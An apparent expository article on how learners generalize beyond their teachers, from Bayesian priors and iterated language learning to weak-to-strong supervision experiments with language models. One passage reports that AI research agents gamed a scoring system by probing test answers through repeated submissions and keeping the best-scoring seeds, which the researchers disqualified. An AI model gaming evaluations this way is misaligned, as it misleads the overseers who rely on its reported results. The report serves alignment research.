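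1. They defined a prior over invented languages, such as the one that contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages with shorter descriptions were more probable.
2. They drew thousands of languages at random from this prior.
3. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of a network on some sentences and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights (its internal numbers before it learns a language) so that the next copy would learn better.

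The third step is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn. McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages it had not encountered. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to do equally well, but the specially trained one came close to the Bayesian learner. The specially trained network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

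They also trained the network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children. With all the text, it predicted words only very slightly better than an ordinary network. The advantage was sometimes larger with less text, as expected, since a prior matters most when evidence is scarce. The network was also usually better at sentences with several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The invented languages had prepared it for patterns that included nesting and repetition.

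McCoy and Griffiths's network has good starting weights but not a prior, according to a critical comment on their work by Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026). A prior keeps influencing what is learned for as long as learning goes on, whereas a network can move away from its starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each small set of examples for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, the network fitted its training examples better but new sentences worse.

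They also argue that the original test was too easy, because it covered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 As, the network got a perfect score on the original test. But it could not predict where a string would end if it had more than 38 As. A Bayesian learner had found the actual rule, which works for any number of As.

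Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, also doubt that the network acquired a preference for simple languages. They found that training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000 languages, if it taught the network something useful, such as counting. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) cites mathematical work that treats learned starting weights as a Bayesian prior, but Well and colleagues reply that the proof covers only much simpler cases.

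Despite these objections, earlier training did help McCoy and Griffiths's network learn new languages from fewer examples. But the objections matter if we think of pretraining as giving a student model a prior. If pretraining only gives the model a good starting point, further training on a supervisor's labels may gradually erase that advantage. McCoy and Griffiths also distinguish their method from ordinary pretraining, which changes a network's biases only as a by-product and did not work well for their purpose.

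### When to overrule a teacher

A learner can use Bayes' rule to decide when to reject what a teacher says. Suppose a student is learning from the moderator who takes sarcastic posts for sincere ones. The student starts out 95% sure that a certain kind of post is sarcastic, and the moderator labels one "sincere". If the student assumes that the moderator mislabels one post in ten, the odds that the post is sarcastic are 95 × 0.1 to 5 × 0.9, or 9.5 to 4.5. This is a probability of 68%, so the student should overrule the label. If the student assumes that the moderator mislabels only one post in a hundred, the probability falls to 16%, and the student should accept the label.

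Suppose the moderator labels three such posts "sincere". If the student treats the moderator's mistakes as independent, the odds of sarcasm become 95 × 0.1³ to 5 × 0.9³, and the probability falls to about 2.5%. The student gives up a correct belief because it has mistaken a systematic error for three independent judgements. If it knew that the moderator always misreads such posts in the same way, the second and third labels would add no information, and its estimate would stay at 68%.

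A Bayesian learner exceeds its teacher when its prior is right and it roughly understands how the teacher chooses examples and makes mistakes. If it misunderstands the teacher, it may copy errors it knew enough to correct, or treat a gap in the teacher's examples as proof that there is nothing to find. If its prior is wrong, it may overrule a teacher who is right. For example, a student might start out 99% sure that a sincere post is sarcastic and assume that one label in ten is wrong. After seeing the correct label, it would still be 92% sure that the post is sarcastic, even though it did the arithmetic correctly.

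Applying this account to a real student model would require knowing the model's prior and its assumptions about its supervisor. Standard fine-tuning rewards the student for matching every label, with no explicit estimate of how often the supervisor is wrong or about what.

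## Why are children's guesses usually right, and should a model's be?

A learner's prior can be wrong, yet children usually guess right about language. They settle on the main-clause rule for questions, and they expect a new word to name an everyday category, which it normally does. This may be because languages have changed over many generations to suit human brains, as Christiansen and Chater (2008) argue in *Language as shaped by the brain*, rather than because brains evolved to suit language.

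### Languages that fit their learners

Children pass on the language forms they find easy to learn, and drop or change the ones they find hard. After enough generations, most of the remaining forms are ones a child would have guessed anyway. A child who guesses as earlier children did tends to be right because those earlier guesses helped shape the language.

Christiansen and Chater also doubt that genes could have adapted to arbitrary rules of grammar. A gene that made one such rule easier to learn would need many generations to spread, and by then speakers would probably have changed the rule. People had also scattered across the world, so if genes had adapted to such rules, each group should have evolved to suit its own language. But a child from anywhere seems able to learn any language about equally well.

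This argument applies only to rules that could easily have been different. The same two researchers accept that genes may have adapted to more stable demands, such as producing speech. A nativist could also agree that languages came to fit their learners, and argue that languages fit an innate grammar, among other things. The nativist would still have to explain where that grammar came from.

*Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution* (Chater and Christiansen, 2010) distinguishes learning to coordinate with other people from learning about the natural world. Suppose some natural process produces the numbers 1, 2, 3. Several rules fit, so the next number need not be 4. But if the task is to continue the sequence as other people would, 4 is clearly the best answer.

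People can coordinate in this way with almost no evidence. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement. Many chose noon at Grand Central Station. They would almost certainly have failed to guess the time and place of a randomly chosen event.

Any bias helps people coordinate as long as they all share it, but a shared bias can mislead them all at once when they try to predict nature.

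### A chain of learners

Linguists use a model called *iterated learning*, which Simon Kirby introduced in 2001, to study how learners shape a language. One learner picks up a language from some sentences, then produces new sentences for the next learner to learn from, and so on. In simulations, Kirby and others found that languages that build sentences from reusable parts survive this process well, because each learner can pick them up from a few examples.

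In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied a chain in which every learner is Bayesian. Each learner works out how probable each language is, given the sentences she has heard, and then picks a language at random with those probabilities. They proved that, far enough down the chain, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, whichever language the first person spoke.

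For example, suppose every learner starts out 80% sure that people speak language A rather than language B. Each hears one sentence, which fits the speaker's own language 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner who hears an A sentence becomes 97% sure of A, and one who hears a B sentence still gives A a 31% chance. A learner whose teacher speaks B therefore ends up speaking A 37% of the time, while a learner whose teacher speaks A switches to B only 9% of the time. If the first person speaks B, the chain goes like this:

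| Learner | Chance that she speaks A |
|---|---|
| 1st | 37% |
| 2nd | 57% |
| 3rd | 68% |
| 5th | 77% |
| 10th | 80% |

At 80%, as many chains switch from A to B as from B to A. Out of 100 such chains, 80 have an A speaker and 20 have a B speaker, and about seven or eight of each group switch at the next step. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first speaker's sentences are a single piece of evidence, whereas the prior affects each learner anew.

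The proof requires learners to share the same prior, know how speakers produce sentences, and choose a language at random in proportion to its probability. It must also be possible to get from any language to any other. If learners always pick the most probable language instead, the result can be very different. In the example, each learner would adopt whichever language her one sentence fitted, and A and B would end up equally common despite the prior. If sentences fitted the speaker's language only 75% of the time, every learner would choose A whatever she heard.

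In Kalish (2007), each participant learned a mathematical function from the previous participant's answers. Over the course of each chain, the answers drifted towards the participants' own biases, as the theory predicts.

Ease of learning can't be the only influence on a language, though. *The brain plus the cultural transmission mechanism determine the nature of language*, a 2008 commentary on Christiansen and Chater, objects that languages must also adapt to constraints outside the mind. A language with one word for everything would be very easy to learn, but nobody could say much in it.

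### Mistakes that become correct

If Simon's parents had taught a whole school of deaf children who never met another signer, the children would probably have settled on the parents' mistaken handshape for vehicles, and that handshape would have been correct in the children's language. Something similar happened in Nicaragua, where young children made an inconsistent system more regular and their version became part of the language.

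Agreement can't correct a mistake about the world in this way. If a program has a security flaw and every reviewer and every model calls it safe, an attacker can still use the flaw.

Children's success with language is weak evidence that a learner's guesses will be right in general, because earlier children helped decide what counts as right. It is more relevant to tasks such as predicting which chatbot answer people will prefer than to finding the best chess move or a flaw in a program, because a student that shares people's biases should often predict their preferences well.

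### A preference for simple functions

A network has biases before it has learned anything. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured these biases in small networks that take seven yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or ways of assigning an answer to every combination. The researchers trained each network on the answers to 64 combinations and tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test.

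To see which functions a network tends to compute before training, the researchers set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. Individual simple functions, whose list of answers has a short description, came up far more often than individual complicated ones. Roughly, each extra bit of description halves a function's chance of appearing but doubles the number of functions. These effects cancel out, so the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complicated one. If every function were equally likely, it would almost always start with a complicated one.

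Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complicated functions. After training, these networks made many more mistakes than the originals when the true function was simple. When it was very complicated, both kinds did poorly. The researchers saw a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits, where the stronger bias helped less after they corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels.

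Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this kind of preference a *soft* inductive bias, because it makes some solutions less likely without ruling any out. He illustrates it by fitting a curve to points. A polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵ can bend to fit almost anything, so he adds a penalty on complexity that is larger for higher powers. The curve then stays straight if the points lie on a line and bends only when a straight line would fit them poorly. On three test problems, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as both a simple quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial, however much data there was.

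A penalized polynomial of this kind can also fit pure noise exactly. So a model may be able to memorize a supervisor's random errors and still generalize reasonably well, though Wilson notes that performance steadily worsens as more labels are wrong. He also cites evidence that larger networks are often more strongly biased toward simple solutions than smaller ones. If so, a student larger than its supervisor may have a better bias as well as more capacity.

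However, the simplest function that fits the labels may be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a problem has gone unsolved for decades, a simple solution is probably a shortcut that works on the training examples and fails elsewhere. "Any review containing 'incredible' is positive" is much simpler than a rule based on what the review means. When a supervisor's systematic error is simpler than the truth, a preference for simplicity makes the student more likely to copy the error.

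Simplicity also can't explain all of a language model's biases. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 came from other biases that arise during training.

### Pretraining as the model's prior

Griffiths and Kalish define a learner's prior as everything that makes the learner more or less ready to adopt a hypothesis, including evidence from other domains, so a prior need not be innate. By that definition, whatever a model learned in pretraining is part of its prior when a supervisor starts to fine-tune it.

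Networks can acquire useful biases this way. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman, 2018) cites a study in which networks trained to recognize objects came to expect, as children do, that a name applies to things of the same shape, though nobody had built that expectation in.

A language model's prior comes mostly from text people wrote, so the model should share many human biases even though it doesn't have a human brain. Those biases should help it guess what people mean or want. On questions of fact, the text helps where the writers were right, but it also contains their misconceptions.

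Pretraining can leave odd preferences too. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave several small language models openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and found that every model gave "heads" a higher probability than "tails". The researchers then stated how often the coin landed on heads. This had little effect on models that had not been trained to follow instructions, which still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Nothing in the design of these networks favours the word "heads", so the preference almost certainly comes from their pretraining text.

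### Do models update like Bayesians?

Gupta and colleagues had more success when they showed the models some flips instead of describing the coin. Picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called *in-context learning*. Three flips made the predictions noticeably better, but even 100 didn't make them perfect.

In another test, the coin's chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' predictions closely matched Bayes' rule with older flips given less weight. For example, if each flip counts for 90% as much as the one after it, a flip ten turns before the latest counts for about 35% as much. The researchers conclude that the models' errors came mostly from poor priors, not faulty updating.

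There is a theoretical reason to expect something like this. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of text it is reading, and Xie and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions an ideal predictor does this as a Bayesian would. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result doesn't cover every prompt people might write, and doesn't show that training, which changes a model's weights, works like Bayesian updating. The second limitation matters for oversight because a student usually learns from its supervisor's labels through training.

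Models also depart from Bayes' rule in context. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models decided in stages whether to convict a defendant. The larger models' beliefs matched a Bayesian's moderately well. But the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The order wouldn't matter to a Bayesian, and telling the models to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove the effect.

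A harder test is whether a model notices that it is considering the wrong kind of rule. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, used sequences of yes/no labels for the numbers 1 to 16, with 8% of labels flipped at random. In one sequence, every label fits the rule "yes from 4 upwards", except that 15 is labelled "no" twice. The number 15 might be an exception, or the rule might be "yes from 4 to 14", which would make 16, not yet labelled, a "no" too. An exact Bayesian calculation gives the first kind of explanation a probability of 21% and the second 71%.

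Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) changed their predictions in response to such evidence, but as a learner would if it were still trying to explain the odd labels with the old kind of rule. When they had to decide whether considering a new kind of rule was worth a price, they made the same choice whatever labels they had seen. The leading models are much larger and may do better. Tiny networks that Li and colleagues trained for this task made nearly ideal decisions, so networks can learn to do it.

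What a model learns also depends on the kind of answers it is trained on. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and find out after each round which one the user wanted. Before fine-tuning, a model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as random guessing would. Fine-tuning on the flights users wanted raised agreement to 69%. Fine-tuning on the assistant's recommendations, some of which were wrong, raised it to 84%.

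That comparison favours the second model because it had learned to imitate the assistant it was scored against. But Tsvilodub and colleagues also found more accurate information about the user's preferences inside the second model than inside the first. Correct answers show a model what was true, but they don't show it what to conclude from limited evidence, as a good reasoner's guesses do.

### Do models and people form the same concepts?

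A prior can favour only rules that the learner has the concepts to express. If a student's concepts differ from its supervisor's, the student may fill a gap in a way the supervisor never considered. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the researcher John Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world leads very different learners to many of the same concepts.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a limited version of this claim. It considers two Bayesian learners who make the same predictions but may explain them with different concepts, and gives conditions under which one learner's concepts must translate into the other's. Roughly, the conditions are that a concept captures everything different observations have in common, and that a learner can work it out even if some of the observations are missing.

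For example, if a coin lands on heads 7,000 times in 10,000 flips, either half of the flips is enough to estimate its bias. Once a learner knows the bias, seeing one half of the flips doesn't help it predict the other. A second learner whose concepts also explain what the two halves have in common must therefore represent the bias in some form. The proof still works if the conditions hold only approximately.

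The shape bias in image networks fits the hypothesis, since children and networks acquire the bias in different ways. Language models also learn from text in which people use our concepts, which is another reason to expect the models to share them.

Sceptics can reply that the proof applies only to two learners that already make the same predictions. A student that surpasses its supervisor, or makes new mistakes, predicts differently from it. Concepts such as "fair" or "helpful" may also be less definite than a coin's bias. Even learners that differ only in their random starting points can learn different rules, as Qin and colleagues' networks did.

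Even if a student shared its teacher's concepts, it might not learn the one the teacher intended. People understand both "this program is safe" and "the reviewer will say this program is safe", and a reviewer's labels may fit either.

### What each explanation predicts for a model

Innate bias, statistical learning and Bayesian generalization are compatible explanations. A Bayesian learner needs a prior, which can come from the network's design and from pretraining. It then uses the statistics of its examples to judge how well each rule fits. But the explanations emphasize different causes, so they lead to different expectations about a student model. In the table, "innate bias" means the network's preferences before pretraining, especially for simple functions.

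| Situation | Innate bias | Statistical learning | Bayesian generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the teaching | The student applies the simplest rule that fits, and is wrong if the truth is more complicated | The student extends the commonest pattern in similar cases, and does worst on rare exceptions | The student relies on its prior, and may take the supervisor's silence as evidence |
| Random error | The student mostly ignores the errors, because only a complicated rule would fit them | The student follows the majority of labels on similar cases, so the errors mostly cancel out | The student discounts the errors, especially if it expects the supervisor to make them |
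| Systematic error | The student copies the error if it is simpler than the truth | The student copies the error more as wrong labels accumulate, unless other evidence outweighs them | The student corrects the error only if its prior is strong and it expects that kind of mistake |
| Ambiguous training that fits two rules | The student chooses the simpler rule, whatever its pretraining text | The student chooses the rule that fits the commoner patterns in its data | The student weighs both rules, and is unsure if they are about equally plausible |

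All three explanations predict that a student will remove most random errors, so that result can't show which one is right. Their predictions differ more for systematic errors. Researchers could keep the labels the same and change only what the student has reason to believe about the supervisor's reliability. If the student then corrects more of the errors, that favours the Bayesian explanation, since such beliefs play no role in the other two.

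Where training has gaps or is ambiguous, researchers could change the pretraining text and keep the network's design. If the student then chooses a different rule, the network's original preferences can't be the whole explanation. The student's confidence would help distinguish between the other two explanations. A Bayesian student should be less confident when the rules it finds plausible give different answers for a case, whereas one that follows the most common pattern could still be confident when it is wrong.

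## Can a model trained by a weaker supervisor do better than that supervisor?

All three explanations allow a student to outperform its supervisor. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this happens in practice. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

### The experiment and its yardstick

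For each task, the researchers trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers to half of the examples. This model was the supervisor, and it then labelled the other half, with mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score, the ceiling, estimates how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

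It wasn't obvious that the student would do better than its supervisor, since its training rewarded it for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. But the researchers hoped that the student had already learned the task in pretraining, so the labels would only have to show it which of its existing abilities to use.

To measure the result, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

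PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models, using 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 language tasks. On average, the students scored 75.1% before this training and 82.5% after it, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors and 86.3% for the ceiling models. The trained students therefore gained 3.3 of a possible 7.1 points over their supervisors, a PGR of 0.46.

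The ceiling is not a strict limit, because students can be right where the ceiling model is wrong. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, Goel and colleagues' students were right 42.2% of the time, so they had learned some things from their supervisors that training on correct answers had not brought out. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time.

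PGR also doesn't account for what the student could do before training. A student that was already far better than its supervisor can get a high PGR without learning anything from the supervisor.

### What the students recovered

The student beat its supervisor in almost every combination that Burns and colleagues tried, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

The students did best on 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Larger students recovered more of the gap. The PGR was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was tiny and the student huge, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

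On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the performance gap. The PGR could exceed 0.4 when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse after fine-tuning on the puzzles than before.

The weakest results came from predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, because the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the same prediction. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably work poorly once models became much more capable than the people judging them.

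They also found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once, because it was starting to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping each student when its accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that peak requires correct answers, which a real supervisor of a superhuman model would not have.

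### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

To reduce this copying, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence term* to the training. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student towards the supervisor's label. The confidence term also pushes it towards whichever answer it already favours. In effect, the student trains on a blend of the two:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

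Here α is the weight on the student's own answer, which counts as 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30%, while the student favours "yes". Without the extra term, the student trains towards 30% and changes its answer to "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student keeps its answer.

The weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn the task from the labels. It reaches 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

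With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few cases, they agreed with the correct answers more often than with their supervisor's labels, although they had trained only on those labels.

But the term made smaller students slightly worse. It strengthens the student's answer whether that answer is right or wrong, so it should help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. It also gives every label the same weight, whereas a Bayesian learner would trust some labels more than others.

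Other methods helped on other tasks, but no method worked on every task. In chess, it helped to train a series of models, each supervised by a somewhat smaller one, but this helped little on the language tasks and not at all on chatbot preferences. For preferences, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without telling it which answers people had liked, and this raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

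### What AI research agents found

By 2026, AI models were working on the problem themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, again used chatbot preferences, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings with each other, then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

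That number may be inflated, because the agents were partly fitting their methods to the test. They never saw the test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score back each time. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Some worked out individual answers by changing one prediction and watching whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, and they recommend testing such methods on entirely new data.

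One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, is Bayesian in form. It goes like this:

1. Before any fine-tuning, ask the strong model which of two chatbot answers is better, using several wordings and putting the answers in both orders. Its average preference is the prior.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of comparison. The clues are how confident the supervisor was, how strongly the strong model preferred one answer, whether that preference held up across wordings, and whether the two models agreed. There are no correct answers to check against, so choose the error rates that best account for the labels the supervisor actually gave.
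3. Combine the prior with each label by Bayes' rule, to get a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on these probabilities instead of the original labels. Then use the newly trained student's opinions to redo the estimates, and go round twice.

Suppose the strong model is 80% sure that answer A is better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right on 60% of comparisons like this one, the odds for A are 0.8 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.6, a probability of 73%, so the student trains towards A even though the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right on 90% of such comparisons, the probability of A falls to 31%, and the student trains towards B.

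Unlike standard fine-tuning, this method explicitly estimates when the supervisor is wrong. But the estimate relies on the strong model's own predictions. If the strong model is consistently wrong about some kind of answer, the method may treat the supervisor's correct answers as errors. If both models make the same mistake, the calculation won't reveal it.

Another method did better than the Bayesian one, reaching 0.93. It gave more weight to labels that matched a true-or-false signal inside the strong model, then rewarded the student for choosing the same answer when the two options swapped places. Wen and colleagues remark that modelling the chance that each label is correct sounds elegant but may do worse than simpler methods.

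### Do the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers tried two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, where the student had to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about twice what people had managed. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

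They also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's publicly released model, using the company's own training system. The score improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. When the researchers asked Sonnet to choose between two answers, its preferences were weak. The prior was therefore close to 50/50, so the supervisor's label decided almost everything and few labels were corrected. The researchers suspect that their way of asking was too crude, because Sonnet had to choose without reasoning first. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but another method scored higher on chat, and it is unknown whether the top-scoring one would have done better.

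Later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied similar agents to ten faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception. The agents' best methods again beat those of experienced researchers.

### Picking out the labels to trust

Weak supervision still typically recovers only part of the gap, according to a summary of the field in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026). One way to recover more is to throw away the labels that are probably wrong.

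In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer was correct from the supervisor's internal activity as it finished the answer. They trained the network on questions with known answers, then applied it to the supervisor's labels on other questions. They kept the labels it rated most trustworthy and trained the student on those.

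The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly. The trained students in each row all had the same number of examples.

| Task, with sizes of supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Trained on a random selection of labels | Trained on trusted labels | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (0.6B, 14B) | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
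| Competition maths (1.7B, 8B) | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen models (0.6B, 14B) | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo models (1B, 13B) | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels were about as good as correct answers, or better, in the first three rows, but much worse in the last. For general knowledge and maths, the students gained only about a point more from the filtered selection than from an unfiltered one.

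Uzunoğlu and colleagues report each student's improvement over its own score before training, as a share of the improvement from training on correct answers. PGR instead starts from the supervisor's score. The difference matters in the first row, where the supervisor scored 52.6% and the student already had a PGR of 0.78 before it was trained on any labels.

In chess, the Qwen student learned more from its supervisor's labels than from the official answers, partly because some official answers were not the best moves. Among the trusted moves that the dataset marked as wrong, a strong chess program often rated the supervisor's move above the official one. But replacing those moves with the official ones lowered the student's score only from 44.1 to 43.6, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter had chosen. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't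 explain the advantage, because a random selection of equally easy puzzles did not help the largest students.

The filter also made training models in steps more useful. When each student went on to supervise a larger one, the last student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model.

The main limitation is that someone has to supply correct answers to train the filter. These answers can come from a different set of questions. For maths, they came from easier problems than those in the final test, which is encouraging for supervising work that is too hard to check. But the filter became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

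A weak supervisor can also help a student improve in subjects other than the one it teaches. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained on maths with the help of a small maths expert improved from 38.9% to 56.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The expert scored 51.8%. An older training method raised the student's score to 54.4%, but left it slightly worse at following instructions than before training.

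### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In all these experiments, the student had learned from a great deal of other material before its supervisor began training it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage by training small networks from scratch on records of games from the chess website Lichess. The training data included only the written moves and the results, not the rules or the board. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players rated up to 1300, and a third on players rated up to 1500.

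The first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but only when the researchers removed nearly all the randomness from how the networks chose moves.

A network trained in this way gives each possible move a probability, roughly the share of players who would make it. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it reproduces the players' mixture of good moves and blunders. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if each teacher contributes equally, a network that picks moves this way can't beat the best of its teachers, because its expected score is an average of theirs.

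A setting called *temperature* changes this. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split equally among four mistakes, at 15% each. At a temperature of 1, the network plays the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which raises the best move to 64%. At a temperature near zero, the network plays the best move almost every time.

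This works like a majority vote. No single player has to be good in every position, as long as the best move gets more votes than any one mistake. Young children did the same thing with "ka" and "po". If most players make the same mistake in some position, the network will make it every time, which is how Simon's regularizing failed with the vehicle handshape.

The vote mattered most in a few critical positions. Lowering the temperature raised the network's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. That fits how weaker players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

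The third network did not surpass its 1500-rated teachers. Zhang and colleagues think that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player who makes occasional mistakes. Voting can't supply what all the players miss. The researchers support this explanation with their finding that moves in common positions varied less when the data included stronger players. They add that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert, because voting only removes errors.

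### How well do weak models stand in for people?

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' networks, which had no better players to learn from, Burns and colleagues' students may have learned some of their skill that way, since their pretraining included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues list this pretraining leakage as one of two ways their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model. The largest models could do many of the language tasks after seeing a few examples in a prompt, so that ability was fairly easy to bring out. A future model might acquire a skill that no person has, perhaps by trial and error. Nobody would have written examples of that skill for the model to read, so it could be harder to bring out with flawed labels.

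Yao and colleagues found a sign that the student's performance depends heavily on what pretraining has already taught it. Across saved copies of two language models, they measured how accurately a very simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's internal activity before the supervisor trained the model. The classifier's accuracy was a better predictor of the student's later performance than the model's accuracy at predicting text. The image experiment that Burns and colleagues ran to avoid leakage was a single test on a task that people find easy.

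The other difference is that people may be easier to imitate than small models. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated their supervisor's mistakes less often, possibly because a small model's mistakes are strange and hard for a large one to reproduce. But a model that has read an enormous amount of human writing is likely to be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when that person is wrong, so it could learn to give the reviewer's answer instead of its own. If so, experiments with small models as supervisors make the problem look easier than it is. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having eight- or nine-year-old schoolchildren supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results are similar.

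## Why does a student correct some of its supervisor's errors?

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every error in them. Students often avoid some of these errors, and since 2024 theorists have proved several results about when a student must end up more accurate than its supervisor. The proofs differ mainly in what stops the student from learning the errors as well as it learns the truth.

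### Wrong labels with right neighbours

Lang and colleagues explain the effect with their crude rule, which judges film reviews by the words "incredible" and "horrible". The rule wrongly labels a review as positive if it calls a film "an incredible burden", but correctly labels one as negative if it says "a horrible burden". A student that gives both reviews the same answer, because they mean the same thing, has to contradict one of the two labels. If the rule labels most such reviews correctly, the student contradicts fewer labels by giving the correct answer.

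To turn this into a theorem, the researchers need three definitions:

- The *neighbourhood* of a case is the set of cases that count as similar to it. For reviews, they used paraphrases with the same true label.
- A student is *robust* at a case if it gives the same answer to that case and to all its neighbours. (They also prove a version in which most of the neighbours are enough.)
- *Expansion*, written c, measures how widely the correctly labelled cases connect to the wrongly labelled ones. Take a large group of correctly labelled cases on which the student is both right and robust. If the group makes up a share p of all correctly labelled cases, its neighbours must include more than c × p of the wrongly labelled ones.

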